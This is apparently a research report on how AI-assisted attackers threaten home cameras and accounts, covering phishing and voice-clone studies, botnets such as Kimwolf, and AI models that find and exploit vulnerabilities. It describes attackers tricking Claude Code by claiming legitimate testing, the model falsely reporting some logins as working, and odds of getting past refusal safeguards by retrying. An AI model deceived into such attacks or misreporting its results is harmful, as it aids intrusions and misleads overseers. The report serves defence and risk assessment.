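
The attackers deceived people into completing older kinds of login check or approving a device. They did not break passkeys, and no passkey signed a challenge for a fake site. An intruder's passkey is still a serious problem after the attack. Maggie McDaniel of the security company iCounter told SC Media that most recovery plans assume that resetting a password and replacing a token is enough.

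### AI-written phishing and cloned voices

Controlled studies suggest that AI already matched human experts at writing phishing messages in 2024. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) divided 101 volunteers into four groups and sent each group a different kind of email. Ordinary spam got 12% to click a link, and emails written by human experts got 54%. Emails that AI researched and wrote without help also got 54%. When a person could correct the AI's work, the rate was 56%.

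With about 25 people in each group, each of the higher rates could be off by around 20 percentage points. The study therefore can't show whether AI or the experts did better, but the gap between personalised emails and ordinary spam is too large to be chance. Also, many people who click a link would not go on to enter a password and code.

In a 2025 study by Heiding and Lermen, *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, AI-written emails deceived about 11% of 108 older volunteers. The researchers used different emails and people, so the lower rate doesn't mean AI became less persuasive.

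On a phone call, an attacker can respond to the target's doubts. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) describes an automated caller built from publicly available AI tools. About 52% of the 240 participants in a test revealed sensitive information, including some whom the researchers had warned about such calls. The information was fictional and the participants were playing a role, so they may have been less careful than they would be with their own accounts.

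People are also poor at recognising artificial voices. In *Warning: Humans cannot reliably detect speech deepfakes*, Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023) played recordings to 529 people, who identified the fake speech 73% of the time. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested newer clones in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*. Their listeners judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time. These listeners knew they were in an experiment, so someone who gets a call that sounds like a worried relative has less reason to suspect a fake than they did.

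Criminals are already using such tools. The Hacker News' *Fake Apple Support AI Calls Target Stolen-Device Owners for Passcodes* (2026) describes AI voice agents that call people whose Apple devices have been stolen. The agents pose as Apple Support, which the victims may well expect to hear from, and ask for the device's passcode, the Apple account password and the current login code.

These studies all used AI models that are now out of date, so they probably understate what a highly capable attacker could do. *AI underscores singular importance of phishing-resistant authentication, Okta says* (Geller, 2026) reports that Okta still thinks AI shouldn't fundamentally change how companies manage logins. That is reasonable for passkeys, which protect users even if they don't notice a lie, but much less reassuring for codes, which users can be tricked into handing over. If an attacker could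 persuade 50% of people instead of 10%, five times as many would give up their codes.

### Whether passkeys defeat a perfect deceiver

Even an AI attacker that could convince anyone of anything couldn't use a fake site to log in with the owner's passkey, provided that the browser and phone were working properly and the service accepted no weaker method. The attacker would still have ways to reach the account that bypass the login step.

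Account recovery is the hardest part to secure. An owner who has lost their only phone can't produce a passkey signature, so the company must either accept some other proof or lock the owner out for good. If it accepts a text message, the attacker can take over the phone number. If a support agent decides, the attacker can imitate the owner's voice and use leaked data to answer personal questions. A second passkey on a hardware key at home avoids most of these risks, but only if the company lets the owner turn off the easier recovery methods. A waiting period of several days, with warnings sent to all the owner's devices, also gives the owner time to object.

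If an owner's passkeys sync through Apple or Google, an attacker who can add a new device to the owner's Apple or Google account may get all of them. Apple and Google ask for further proof before they release the passkeys, such as the passcode of one of the owner's existing devices. A perfect deceiver could trick the owner into revealing that passcode too, which is one reason the fake Apple Support calls are dangerous. A hardware key does not sync, so the attacker would have to obtain the physical key.

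A passkey can't protect an account from malicious software that controls the phone or browser. Such software can steal the session token after a genuine login, or display one request while the passkey signs another. The security company SquareX demonstrated a malicious browser extension that generates its own key pair when someone creates a passkey and sends a copy of the private key to the attacker (The Hacker News, 2025). SquareX presented this as a failure of passkeys, but *Unpacking Passkeys Pwned* rightly objects that the victim must already have installed the extension. The attack doesn't defeat the passkey protocol, but the owner can still lose the account.

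The attacker can also persuade the owner to log in to the real site and do something harmful there. A camera owner might add a "technician" as a shared user, approve a device code or turn off two-factor authentication to "fix" a fault. Some fraud needs no access to an account. Between 3 and 5 August 2026, criminals sent more than a million emails posing as chief executives and asking staff to pay fake invoices. The Hacker News' *Attackers Use Passkey Phishing to Hijack Microsoft Cloud Accounts and Exfiltrate Data* (2026) reports that the criminals probably used AI to write the emails.

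Services can make some of these actions harder. Microsoft recommends that companies block device-code logins unless they need them, and require a phishing-resistant login before anyone can register a new authentication method. If Google had required a signature from the existing passkey before accepting a new one, the relay in the iAuthFlow demonstration could not have supplied it. An attacker could still talk the owner into adding the attacker's passkey on the real site. To reduce that risk, the service can state plainly what the owner is about to approve and delay the most dangerous changes, but a convincing attacker may persuade the owner to ignore the warning and wait out the delay.

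## Taking over a device or its network without breaking encryption

An attacker can take over a home camera directly, even if its owner uses a passkey and never falls for a fake call. Encryption in transit doesn't help then, because the attacker can get the picture before the camera encrypts it. The attacker can also use the keys stored in the camera, so its connections to the company's server still look genuine.

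### Ways in that skip the owner's login

A camera is a small computer, usually running Linux, and it may accept logins or commands in several ways. The cloud account that the owner protects with a second factor is only one of them.

Some cheap cameras and routers ship with the same administrator password on every unit. An attacker who can connect to such a device only has to try a short list of well-known passwords. Two-factor authentication doesn't stop this, because the local login doesn't require a second factor.

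Encrypting a connection doesn't stop an attacker from guessing passwords over it. IntelFusions' *FlyLegit botnet hijacks Linux and IoT devices for DDoS* (2026) describes a botnet, a network of hijacked devices under one operator's control, that tries weak passwords over Telnet, an old remote-login service without encryption. According to an analysis by the security company Fortinet, reported in ASCII.jp's *エッジデバイスを悪用し被害者を永続的なプロキシに変えるLinuxボットネット「Evooo1Bot」* (2026), another botnet, Evooo1Bot, guesses passwords over SSH, which encrypts the whole session. The encryption hides the guesses from eavesdroppers but doesn't prevent them, because the attacker is one of the two parties to the session.

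Other devices have an exposed service, a program that accepts connections it should refuse. Manufacturers use debugging services to configure and test devices in the factory, and some leave them on afterward. Such a service may accept commands without a login from anyone who can reach it, so two-factor authentication can't protect it. Home routers normally block connections that start on the internet, but many let a camera open a path through the router so that its owner can watch from elsewhere, and strangers can use the same path.

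Even a camera with a strong password and no forgotten services must receive, decrypt and read a request before it can check who sent it. If the code that does this mishandles memory, an attacker may be able to run their own software on the camera without logging in. TLS does not prevent this, because the attacker can open their own TLS connection and the camera will decrypt the malicious request.

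Some flaws let attackers bypass the password check. FlyLegit exploits one in Dasan home routers that has been public since 2018. Fortinet saw Evooo1Bot use ten known flaws, catalogued between 2007 and 2025, many in Netgear, Tenda and D-Link routers. Attackers keep using old flaws because so many devices never receive a patch.

### What a hostile router can and cannot do

Routers attract attackers because they are reachable from the internet and carry the traffic of every device in the home. Constantin (2026) reports in *A Chinese state-linked botnet has grown to 1,500 hacked routers* that JDY, a botnet linked to the Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon, has doubled in size to about 1,500 routers. JDY scans for devices with a new vulnerability within hours of its disclosure.

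An attacker who controls the router does not automatically control the camera, and the router passes on the camera's TLS traffic without having the keys. To get the video, the attacker might change the router's settings for DNS, the system that converts a name such as homecam.example into a numerical address. When the camera looked up its company's server, it would then receive the address of the attacker's machine. Krebs on Security (2026), the journalist Brian Krebs's site, warns that attackers who get into a home network could change DNS settings in this way.

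But that machine lacks the private key that matches the company's certificate, so a camera that checks properly ends the connection without uploading the clip.

| What the attacker can do | With control of the router | With control of the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Find out which servers the camera contacts, and when | Yes | Yes |
| Block the camera's traffic | Yes, and every other device's | Yes |
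| Read video sent over properly checked TLS | No | Yes, before the camera encrypts it |
| Switch on the microphone or speaker | No | Yes |
| Use the camera's private key | No | Yes |
| Connect to other devices in the home | Yes | Yes, unless the router keeps them apart |

A burglar may only need to block the camera's traffic so that it can't send an alert. An attacker can also block firmware updates so that an old flaw stays unpatched. A signature lets the camera detect a fake update, but it doesn't help the camera detect that a real one was blocked. For that, the camera would have to warn its owner after a long time without contact from the update server.

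An attacker who controls the router can learn a lot from encrypted traffic without decrypting it. A device usually sends the server's name unencrypted when it starts a TLS connection. The attacker could use a few weeks of these names, along with the bursts of data that devices send when they detect movement, to work out which devices a family owns, when they leave for work and when they go on holiday.

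A router controlled by an attacker is most dangerous because it gives the attacker access to devices that strangers cannot normally reach. The attacker can then try default passwords and look for debugging services on cameras, printers and televisions. Some cameras also send unencrypted video to other devices in the home, and the attacker may be able to read it directly from the router. If a camera has a unique password, no unnecessary services and encrypted local traffic, the attacker would have to find a flaw in its software.

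Two-factor authentication rarely protects the router, because most home routers ask only for a password and a flaw may let the attacker bypass even that. It still protects the owner's camera account. A compromised router can't read a password or code that the owner types into the genuine site over TLS.

### The manufacturer's cloud service and updates

Most home cameras keep a connection open to the manufacturer's servers so that the phone app can reach the cameras through the router. The manufacturer can use this connection to start a camera's video stream, change its settings or install an update. An intruder who takes over the servers can do the same to many cameras at once.

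Verkada sells cloud-connected cameras to businesses and public institutions. In March 2021, hackers got into a server that its support staff used to maintain customers' cameras. Verkada said credentials on the server let the hackers bypass its login system, including two-factor authentication. According to the FTC, they could watch more than 150,000 live feeds, some from psychiatric hospitals, schools and prison cells.

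Even perfect encryption of the connections between Verkada's cameras and its servers would not have stopped those intruders, and neither would a customer's second factor, because the intruders entered through the company's own tool. End-to-end encryption would have made the video unreadable to the service, but someone in control of the service could still have turned cameras off.

A cloud service can expose customers without any attack. In February 2024, the camera company Wyze said that about 13,000 customers had received images from other people's cameras. Each customer had logged in properly, but overloaded software had mixed up which camera belonged to which account as the service recovered from an outage.

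Updates give a manufacturer even more power, since new firmware can change everything a device does. A signature check does not stop an attacker who gets into the manufacturer's update system and has malicious software signed there. In 2018, attackers did this at the computer maker Asus. Kaspersky, the security company that discovered the attack, counted more than 57,000 of its customers who had installed the malicious update, which carried a genuine Asus signature. The attackers were targeting only about 600 specific computers.

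Sometimes the manufacturer is the attacker. The Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (November 2026) concluded with high confidence that Videostrong, a Chinese maker of Android TV boxes, had deliberately put a backdoor in its products and sold criminals access to them. The resulting botnet included more than 1.3 million boxes. Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) explains that the malicious software loaded when the owner first switched on a box, which let it get past Google's tests for manufacturers.

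Zorz (2026) reports in *Google disrupts XCPE botnet, bans the company behind it* that the botnet's operators could take live screenshots, enter keystrokes and run commands on the boxes. Deleting the malicious app did not help, because it reinstalled itself from protected storage after a restart. Google and its partners shut down the control servers, and Google has since tightened its firmware checks. The same software turned up in some medical devices for remote care. A strong password and second factor would offer a patient little protection if the device's manufacturer had sold access to it.

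### From Mirai to Kimwolf

In 2016, the Mirai botnet exploited default passwords to take over hundreds of thousands of cameras, video recorders and routers. It tried about 60 common combinations of username and password on each device. That October, it made sites such as Twitter and Netflix unreachable for many people by launching a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack on the DNS company Dyn. In a DDoS attack, many devices send so much traffic that the target cannot cope. Mirai's creators published its code, and criminals still build on it. *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet 'Evooo1Bot' Turns Victims Into Proxies* (Poireault, 2026) reports on one of the latest descendants, which appeared in July 2026.

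Mirai searched for devices that were directly reachable from the internet. Kimwolf, a much larger botnet that spread rapidly in late 2025, reached devices behind home routers. It did so through residential proxies, services that let paying customers send their traffic through other people's home connections. Krebs on Security describes how the attack worked:

1. A phone app or a cheap TV box in the home contained proxy software, often without the owner's knowledge. This software opened a connection to the proxy company, and the router allowed it because the connection started inside the home.
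2. Kimwolf's operators became customers of the proxy company and asked to connect to a name on the internet. The company blocked requests for private home addresses, but its check did not catch a name whose DNS record pointed to one.
3. The proxy software followed that record and connected to a device in the same home, or to the device it was running on.
4. Many TV boxes had a debugging service switched on that gave full control without a password. The operators used it to install Kimwolf.

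The attackers didn't break any encryption or log in to any of the owner's devices or accounts. The owner didn't need to have bought a device with proxy software, either. If a visitor had a phone app containing that software and joined the Wi-Fi for a few days, the attackers could use the app to infect the owner's TV box and digital photo frame.

Synthient, a startup that tracks proxy services, counted more than two million devices infected by the KimWolf botnet in early January 2026. About two-thirds were TV boxes with no authentication. The Chinese security company XLab estimated at least 1.8 million infected devices. US prosecutors put the number at more than one million, according to Help Net Security's *Suspected KimWolf botnet admin arrested over DDoS-for-hire operation*. The article also lists web cameras among the targets. Nobody can count such a botnet exactly, because home internet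 addresses change and people switch their televisions off.

Kimwolf's operators rented the devices out for DDoS attacks and used them to relay advertising fraud and attempts to take over other people's accounts. The relayed traffic appears to come from the device owner's home. In March, the U.S. Justice Department announced action against Kimwolf and three other botnets, Aisuru, JackSkid and Mossad, in *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks*. Together, the four botnets had infected more than three million devices. Some of their attacks reached about 30 terabits per second, a record, and some victims lost tens of thousands of dollars.

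The botnet was hard to remove. After one takedown, it grew back from almost nothing to two million devices within a couple of days, because the homes it had come from were still open. In February, Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, found a version that looked up its control servers through the Ethereum blockchain, where investigators can't seize a record as they can an ordinary domain. That version also had a hidden service on the anonymity network Tor as a backup.

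Blocking Kimwolf's route into home networks seems to have worked better than seizing servers alone. Dozens of proxy companies corrected their filters after Synthient's research, which helped break Kimwolf into much smaller pieces. But anyone who gets onto the same home network by another route can still take over the TV boxes.

A highly capable AI attacker could repeat any of this with existing techniques. It could also use the access more carefully, spying on a few chosen households instead of sending so much traffic that investigators notice. The proxy researcher Riley Kilmer told Krebs on Security (2026) that attackers who know a company has an infected device can enter through it and then move to other machines on the network.

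### How intrusions begin

Attackers now break into organisations more often by exploiting software flaws than by using stolen logins. Verizon's 2026 report covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, according to Security Point Break (2026). Exploited vulnerabilities began 31% of them, up from 20% a year earlier, and credential abuse began 13%. Credential abuse fell partly because Verizon changed how it counts deception. The incidents took place between November 2024 and October 2025, and this was the first time in the report's 19 years that stolen credentials were not the most common starting point, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). The data comes from Verizon, companies that investigate breaches, law enforcement and other industry sources, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*.

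*M-Trends 2026* (2026) counts only intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, investigated in 2025. Its result is nearly the same, as exploits started 32% of them. Google's summary of the report (2026) puts voice phishing second at 11%, while email phishing fell from 14% to 6% in a year.

Intrusions into cloud systems began differently. According to Mandiant figures reported by SecurityWeek, 23% started with voice phishing, 17% with the compromise of another company, 16% with stolen credentials, 15% with email phishing and only 6% with exploits. This is probably because cloud companies fix their own software quickly, so attackers try to get a login instead. A home camera system has both kinds of target. Better login checks would be the most useful protection for the cloud account, while the camera and router need better software.

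Both reports mainly cover organisations that noticed an intrusion and had it investigated. A household whose camera joins a botnet will probably never know, and would be unlikely to hire a firm like Mandiant to investigate if it did. The botnets suggest that crude weaknesses, such as default passwords and services with no login, matter much more in homes than these percentages imply.

### What limits the damage

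Removing a service protects a device better than guarding it, because even a highly capable attacker cannot exploit code that isn't running. Manufacturers can ship cameras with debugging switched off and design them to start all connections themselves, so they never have to accept one from the internet. Owners can turn off remote access they don't use and stop the router from opening ports automatically. Unit 42 says that disabling the debugging service on TV boxes, or allowing it only over a cable, removes Kimwolf's main way of spreading.

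Owners can also put devices they don't trust on a separate network. Many routers offer a guest network that can reach the internet but not the family's phones and computers. An infected TV box on the guest network may still reach other devices there unless the router isolates each one. The separation also doesn't protect the box if its proxy software can connect to its own debugging service, as some boxes allowed. An attacker who takes over the router can remove the separation.

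Some protections have to be built into the device. A manufacturer can keep a camera's private key in a security chip that signs challenges without releasing the key. An attacker who takes over the camera's software can use the chip to sign challenges while that control lasts, but can't copy the key to impersonate the camera afterwards. The chip doesn't protect the video, because the main processor still has to handle it.

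Memory-safe programming languages, such as Rust, prevent most of the errors that let a malformed request overwrite neighbouring memory. The program stops or reports an error instead of running the attacker's code. Google reported in 2024 that memory errors had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24%, as its developers wrote more new code in these languages. But Rust would not have stopped Kimwolf, because the debugging service worked as its programmers intended.

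Restricting each program's privileges limits what an attacker gains from the flaws that remain. In many cheap cameras, every program runs with full control of the device, so one error in the settings page exposes the video, the keys and the firmware. A better design runs the settings page as a separate program that cannot open the video stream or install software. An attacker who takes over that program needs a second flaw to reach anything valuable. An AI attacker may well find one, but only in code that the manufacturer can keep small and check closely.

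## How the answer changes as AI gets better at finding vulnerabilities

Even a camera with a unique password and no unnecessary services runs software that contains errors. Turning one of those errors into a working attack used to take a specialist days or weeks, which few people would spend on a stranger's camera. If AI can do the same work cheaply, encryption and two-factor authentication may matter much less. The argument has four premises:

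1. The software in connected devices contains many flaws that an attacker could exploit.
2. Stronger AI finds and exploits these flaws more cheaply.
3. An attacker who exploits a device gets its data or controls it, whatever encryption it uses.
4. Manufacturers and owners can't fix the flaws fast enough.

If all four are true, an attacker can bypass the encryption and the login on almost any device. The evidence supports them fairly well for a cheap camera that no longer gets updates, but less well for a recent phone.

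### Whether device software contains many exploitable flaws

In April 2026, Anthropic tested how well Claude Mythos Preview, the model that later found the attack on HAWK, could find errors in ordinary software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model found and exploited unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. The researchers put each program on an isolated system and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. Many copies of the model worked at once, each starting from a different file, and a final copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

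Some of the flaws were very old. One had been in OpenBSD for 27 years and let anyone who could connect to a machine running it crash that machine. OpenBSD is an operating system with a strong reputation for security, and some firewalls and routers use it.

Another flaw was in FFmpeg, a library that many programs use to decode video, including H.264, a format common in home cameras. FFmpeg numbers the sections of each picture and used the number 65,535 to mean "no section here". Real video has only a few sections per picture, but an attacker can make a picture with 65,536 sections, so that one section's number matches the marker. FFmpeg then writes outside its own memory. The mistake dates from 2003 and became a vulnerability in 2010. Testers had fed FFmpeg millions of random videos without finding it. Carlini and colleagues think it would be hard to turn this flaw into a working attack.

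If software this heavily tested still has such errors, a camera manufacturer's own code, which few outsiders have examined, probably has more. Keeping the code private offers little protection, because Mythos Preview could reconstruct plausible source code from a finished program and search it for flaws. Anthropic's researchers used this method to find firmware flaws that gave them full control of smartphones.

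The model also found flaws in web applications that let an attacker log in without the password or the two-factor code. A second factor can't protect an account if the software that checks it has a flaw like this.

But many flaws are useless to attackers. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that attackers had used only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities that Anthropic or its partners had found by November. The maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, had assessed 25 of the 34 published reports about it. They rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and rated the other six low severity.

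The curl result is a good reason not to take large totals at face value, but curl's maintainers review its code unusually carefully, and most device manufacturers do not review theirs as closely. The other figure is weaker evidence because attackers who can still get in with default passwords have little need for new flaws. Even if most flaws are harmless, an attacker needs only one serious flaw in code they can reach.

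### Whether stronger AI makes attacks cheaper

Finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it are different skills. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier says Mythos does not find vulnerabilities better than other models, and criticises Anthropic for withholding details. Epoch AI, a research organisation, concluded from benchmark scores that Mythos Preview was a major advance in writing exploits. Both could be right. Easier exploit writing matters more to device owners than better flaw-finding, because a flaw does no harm until someone can exploit it.

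Anthropic tested how well its models could exploit known flaws in the Firefox browser. Its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview wrote 181. The test left out Firefox's sandbox, which confines a hijacked web page, so these exploits would not have taken over a real computer by themselves.

Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old error in FreeBSD, another operating system, and wrote a complete exploit for it within several hours, with no human help after the first request. A file-sharing service accepted nearly 400 bytes of data into a space with room for 96, and the excess overwrote neighbouring memory. The exploit lets a stranger on the internet take full control of the server without logging in. Two standard protections that would have made the attack harder happened not to apply to that code.

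It did less well against Linux, which most cameras and routers use. It found many memory errors that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it could not turn any of them into a remote takeover, because Linux has several layers of protection. It did write nearly a dozen exploits that let someone with an ordinary account on a Linux machine take full control of it, each combining two to four flaws. Cheap devices often run old versions of Linux with fewer of these protections, so the failure is better evidence about well-maintained servers than about typical cameras.

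| Task | Cost in model usage | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A thousand runs on OpenBSD | Under $20,000 | The 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other findings |
| Several hundred runs on FFmpeg | About $10,000 | Several important vulnerabilities |
| Exploiting one published Linux flaw | Under $1,000 and half a day | Full control for an ordinary user |
| Combining two published Linux flaws | Under $2,000 and less than a day | Full control for an ordinary user |

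The single run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Even $20,000 is cheap for an attack on a popular device. If a camera has sold a million units, $20,000 comes to two cents per camera.

The Linux exploits in the table started from fixes that the Linux developers had already published. Attackers can locate a flaw by comparing the code before and after its fix. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview 100 known memory flaws in Linux from 2024 and 2025. It picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half. The two that Anthropic published need a permission that most well-secured machines don't grant. Still, a security update now gives attackers an easy starting point against every device that hasn't installed it.

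Exploiting one program is only part of an attack on a network. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated networks and measures how far AI models get without help. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a weakly defended company network that takes 32 steps to take over, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts. By May, a newer version had succeeded in six of ten and was the first model to solve a second network.

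AISI then built a much harder one, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both OpenAI models took it over in every completed run. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and that its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

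AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, and no security team was watching the network. The lack of defenders makes the test a poor guide to attacks on a large bank, but it matters much less for homes, which don't have security teams either.

Tests on real products show clearer limits. For *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models, used real software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14% to 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the most difficult group.

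Most people can use these models only with safeguards on. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a test of tricks for getting forbidden hacking help. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting at least one answer. OpenAI also monitors accounts and restricts suspicious ones. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that in one test, Claude Opus 5.5's safeguards for ordinary users blocked all 50 hacking tasks, while the unrestricted model completed 34.

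Open-weight models are harder to control because anyone can download them and remove their safeguards, and their makers can't recall them. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that a Chinese open-weight model released in October matched Anthropic's June model on three new test networks. In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. If that gap holds, criminals will be able to run a model comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra without restrictions by about the middle of 2027.

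### Attacks that AI has already carried out

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and got into a few of them. The attackers told the model it was doing legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people approved the main decisions.

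The AI looked for flaws in systems reachable from the internet and wrote code to exploit them. Once inside, it collected usernames and passwords and tried them on other systems. It sometimes reported logins as working when they were not. The attackers' tools included ordinary password-guessing programs, but Anthropic described no attack on a cipher.

Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during tests in the summer of 2026. In most cases they used basic methods, such as trying exposed login details.

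Criminals and state-sponsored groups now use programs that guide an AI model through an attack, many of them built for authorised security testing. The most prominent is Artex, which was reportedly used in an intrusion at the European Commission in October. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The NCSC says none of the weaknesses these attackers exploit are new. But an AI attacker can find flaws in minutes that might once have gone unnoticed for years, such as a forgotten key or a command interface without a login.

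These accounts show which protections are failing now, and none of them mentions anyone breaking encryption. That doesn't rule out AI being able to break it, because attackers generally choose the easiest method that works.

When the NCSC published its annual report on 3 November, officials had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in newly discovered vulnerabilities (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). This may be because criminals need time to adopt new tools. The NCSC also notes that current AI attacks are noisy and easy to detect, but that helps little in a household where nobody monitors for attacks.

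### Whether an exploited device gives up its data

Encryption doesn't stop an attacker who has taken over all of a camera's software, but many exploits give less access than that. The OpenBSD flaw can crash a firewall but doesn't expose the traffic passing through it. Taking over a company's server doesn't expose end-to-end encrypted video. An attacker who controls a phone's web browser may still need two more exploits to reach the camera app.

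AI is getting better at supplying those extra exploits. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic was most worried by Mythos Preview's ability to combine flaws into complete attacks. Suppose an attacker has to get past three independent barriers. If its chance of passing each one rises from 10% to 70%, the chance that the whole attack succeeds rises from one in a thousand to about one in three. These figures are invented, but they show how quickly layers of protection can lose their value when an attacker gets better at passing all of them.

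Carlini and colleagues expect measures that only make an attack tedious to lose much of their value, because tedium doesn't slow a model down as it does a person. Moving a camera's settings page to an unusual address is one such measure. Measures that make an attack impossible without another flaw, such as restricting each program's privileges, should hold up better.

A single exploit is often enough to compromise a cheap camera, but on a phone that isolates its apps from each other, encryption and permissions can still protect some of the data.

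### Whether defenders can fix flaws fast enough

Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public in April. It gave the model to selected companies and other organisations so that they could repair important software first, an effort it calls Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on 22 May that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own systems. Anthropic had also searched over 1,000 open-source projects, with these results:

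| Flaws of high or critical severity in open-source projects | Number |
|---|---|
| Found, by the model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to the maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Across all severities, the Cloud Security Alliance counted 1,596 reports sent to 281 projects, and 97 patches, by the same date. Many of the reports were only a few weeks old, and Anthropic said it was probably missing some fixes. It also said that maintainers, many of them volunteers, were overloaded. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

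The gap between flaws found and flaws fixed has since grown. By October, according to The Hacker News, Anthropic said its partners had verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, and its own open-source searches had added 5,500. Anthropic's public list of open-source findings had reached 37,966 by 2 November, but only 217 were marked as fixed. According to VulnCheck, the list had grown by nearly 12,000 findings in two months, with 15 more fixes. More than 1,600 entries were duplicates, and Anthropic had withdrawn 419.

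Anthropic's list appears to miss many fixes, because VulnCheck, which calls these numbers damning, counted 442 published vulnerabilities, about twice the number of fixes listed. Even if the true number of fixes were ten times the number listed, most of the findings would remain open.

Organisations that control their own code do much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using another Anthropic model to check their own software patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The NCSC's chief executive said in November that the Linux project had fixed over 1,000 in one month.

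A fix protects a connected device only once the device installs it. Suppose a manufacturer has sold a million cameras, publishes an update on day 0, and half of the remaining unpatched cameras install it every 30 days. The number still exposed after t days is

1,000,000 × 2^(−t/30)

An attacker with a working exploit on day 1 finds about 977,000 exposed cameras. If writing the exploit takes until day 30, the attacker finds 500,000. The table also shows a case where half the remaining unpatched cameras update every three days, and one where a fifth of the owners never install updates and the rest update at the original rate.

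| Exploit ready | Half update every 30 days | Half update every 3 days | A fifth never update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update exists | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Day 1 | 977,000 | 794,000 | 982,000 |
| Day 7 | 851,000 | 198,000 | 881,000 |
| Day 30 | 500,000 | 1,000 | 600,000 |
| Day 365 | 200 | Almost none | 200,000 |

Updating ten times faster makes a large difference if the attacker needs a month to develop an exploit, but a much smaller one if the attacker needs a day. The manufacturer would have to update most of the cameras within hours to protect them from an exploit that is ready on day 1. But a faulty update sent to every camera at once could disable them all.

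After the Zero Energy result, NCSC told organisations in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that AI's progress changes their risks. It advised them to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Few device manufacturers can patch that quickly today.

### Why AI may eventually help defenders more

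Carlini and colleagues expect AI to favour defenders in the long run. They compare AI with fuzzing, which automatically feeds a program random data until it crashes. When fuzzing tools first appeared, people feared they would mostly help attackers, and attackers did use them. Fuzzing is now one of the main ways developers find errors.

Defenders have some advantages. A manufacturer can use AI to search a camera's firmware for vulnerabilities before the camera goes on sale, while an attacker has to wait for the product. The manufacturer also has the source code and knows what the program should do.

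A program that nobody changes also has a finite number of flaws. Suppose a camera's firmware has 100, and the manufacturer's AI finds and fixes 90 of them. An attacker whose AI is equally good but searches independently would find about nine of the remaining ten. If both systems tend to notice the same errors, the attacker would find far fewer. The duplicates on Anthropic's list are mildly encouraging because they show that different searchers find some of the same flaws.

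Real programs keep changing, however, and every new feature or repair can bring new errors. The Hacker News cites work by the companies 1Password and Veracode showing that patches written by AI can introduce security risks.

Memory-safe languages and formal verification are more promising because they remove whole classes of errors instead of individual ones, but they also have gaps. Mythos Preview found a memory error in a program that keeps the virtual computers on a cloud server apart, even though the program was written in a memory-safe language. The error was in one of the few places where the programmers had needed to bypass the language's protections so that the program could communicate with hardware. Mythos Preview could not turn the error into a full exploit. Device firmware has a lot of code that controls hardware, so it will also need to bypass these protections in places.

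Attackers have the advantage for now. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, because automated defences aren't reliable enough. An attacker loses little if their AI fails repeatedly, but a defender's AI could hurt someone by wrongly disconnecting a medical monitor.

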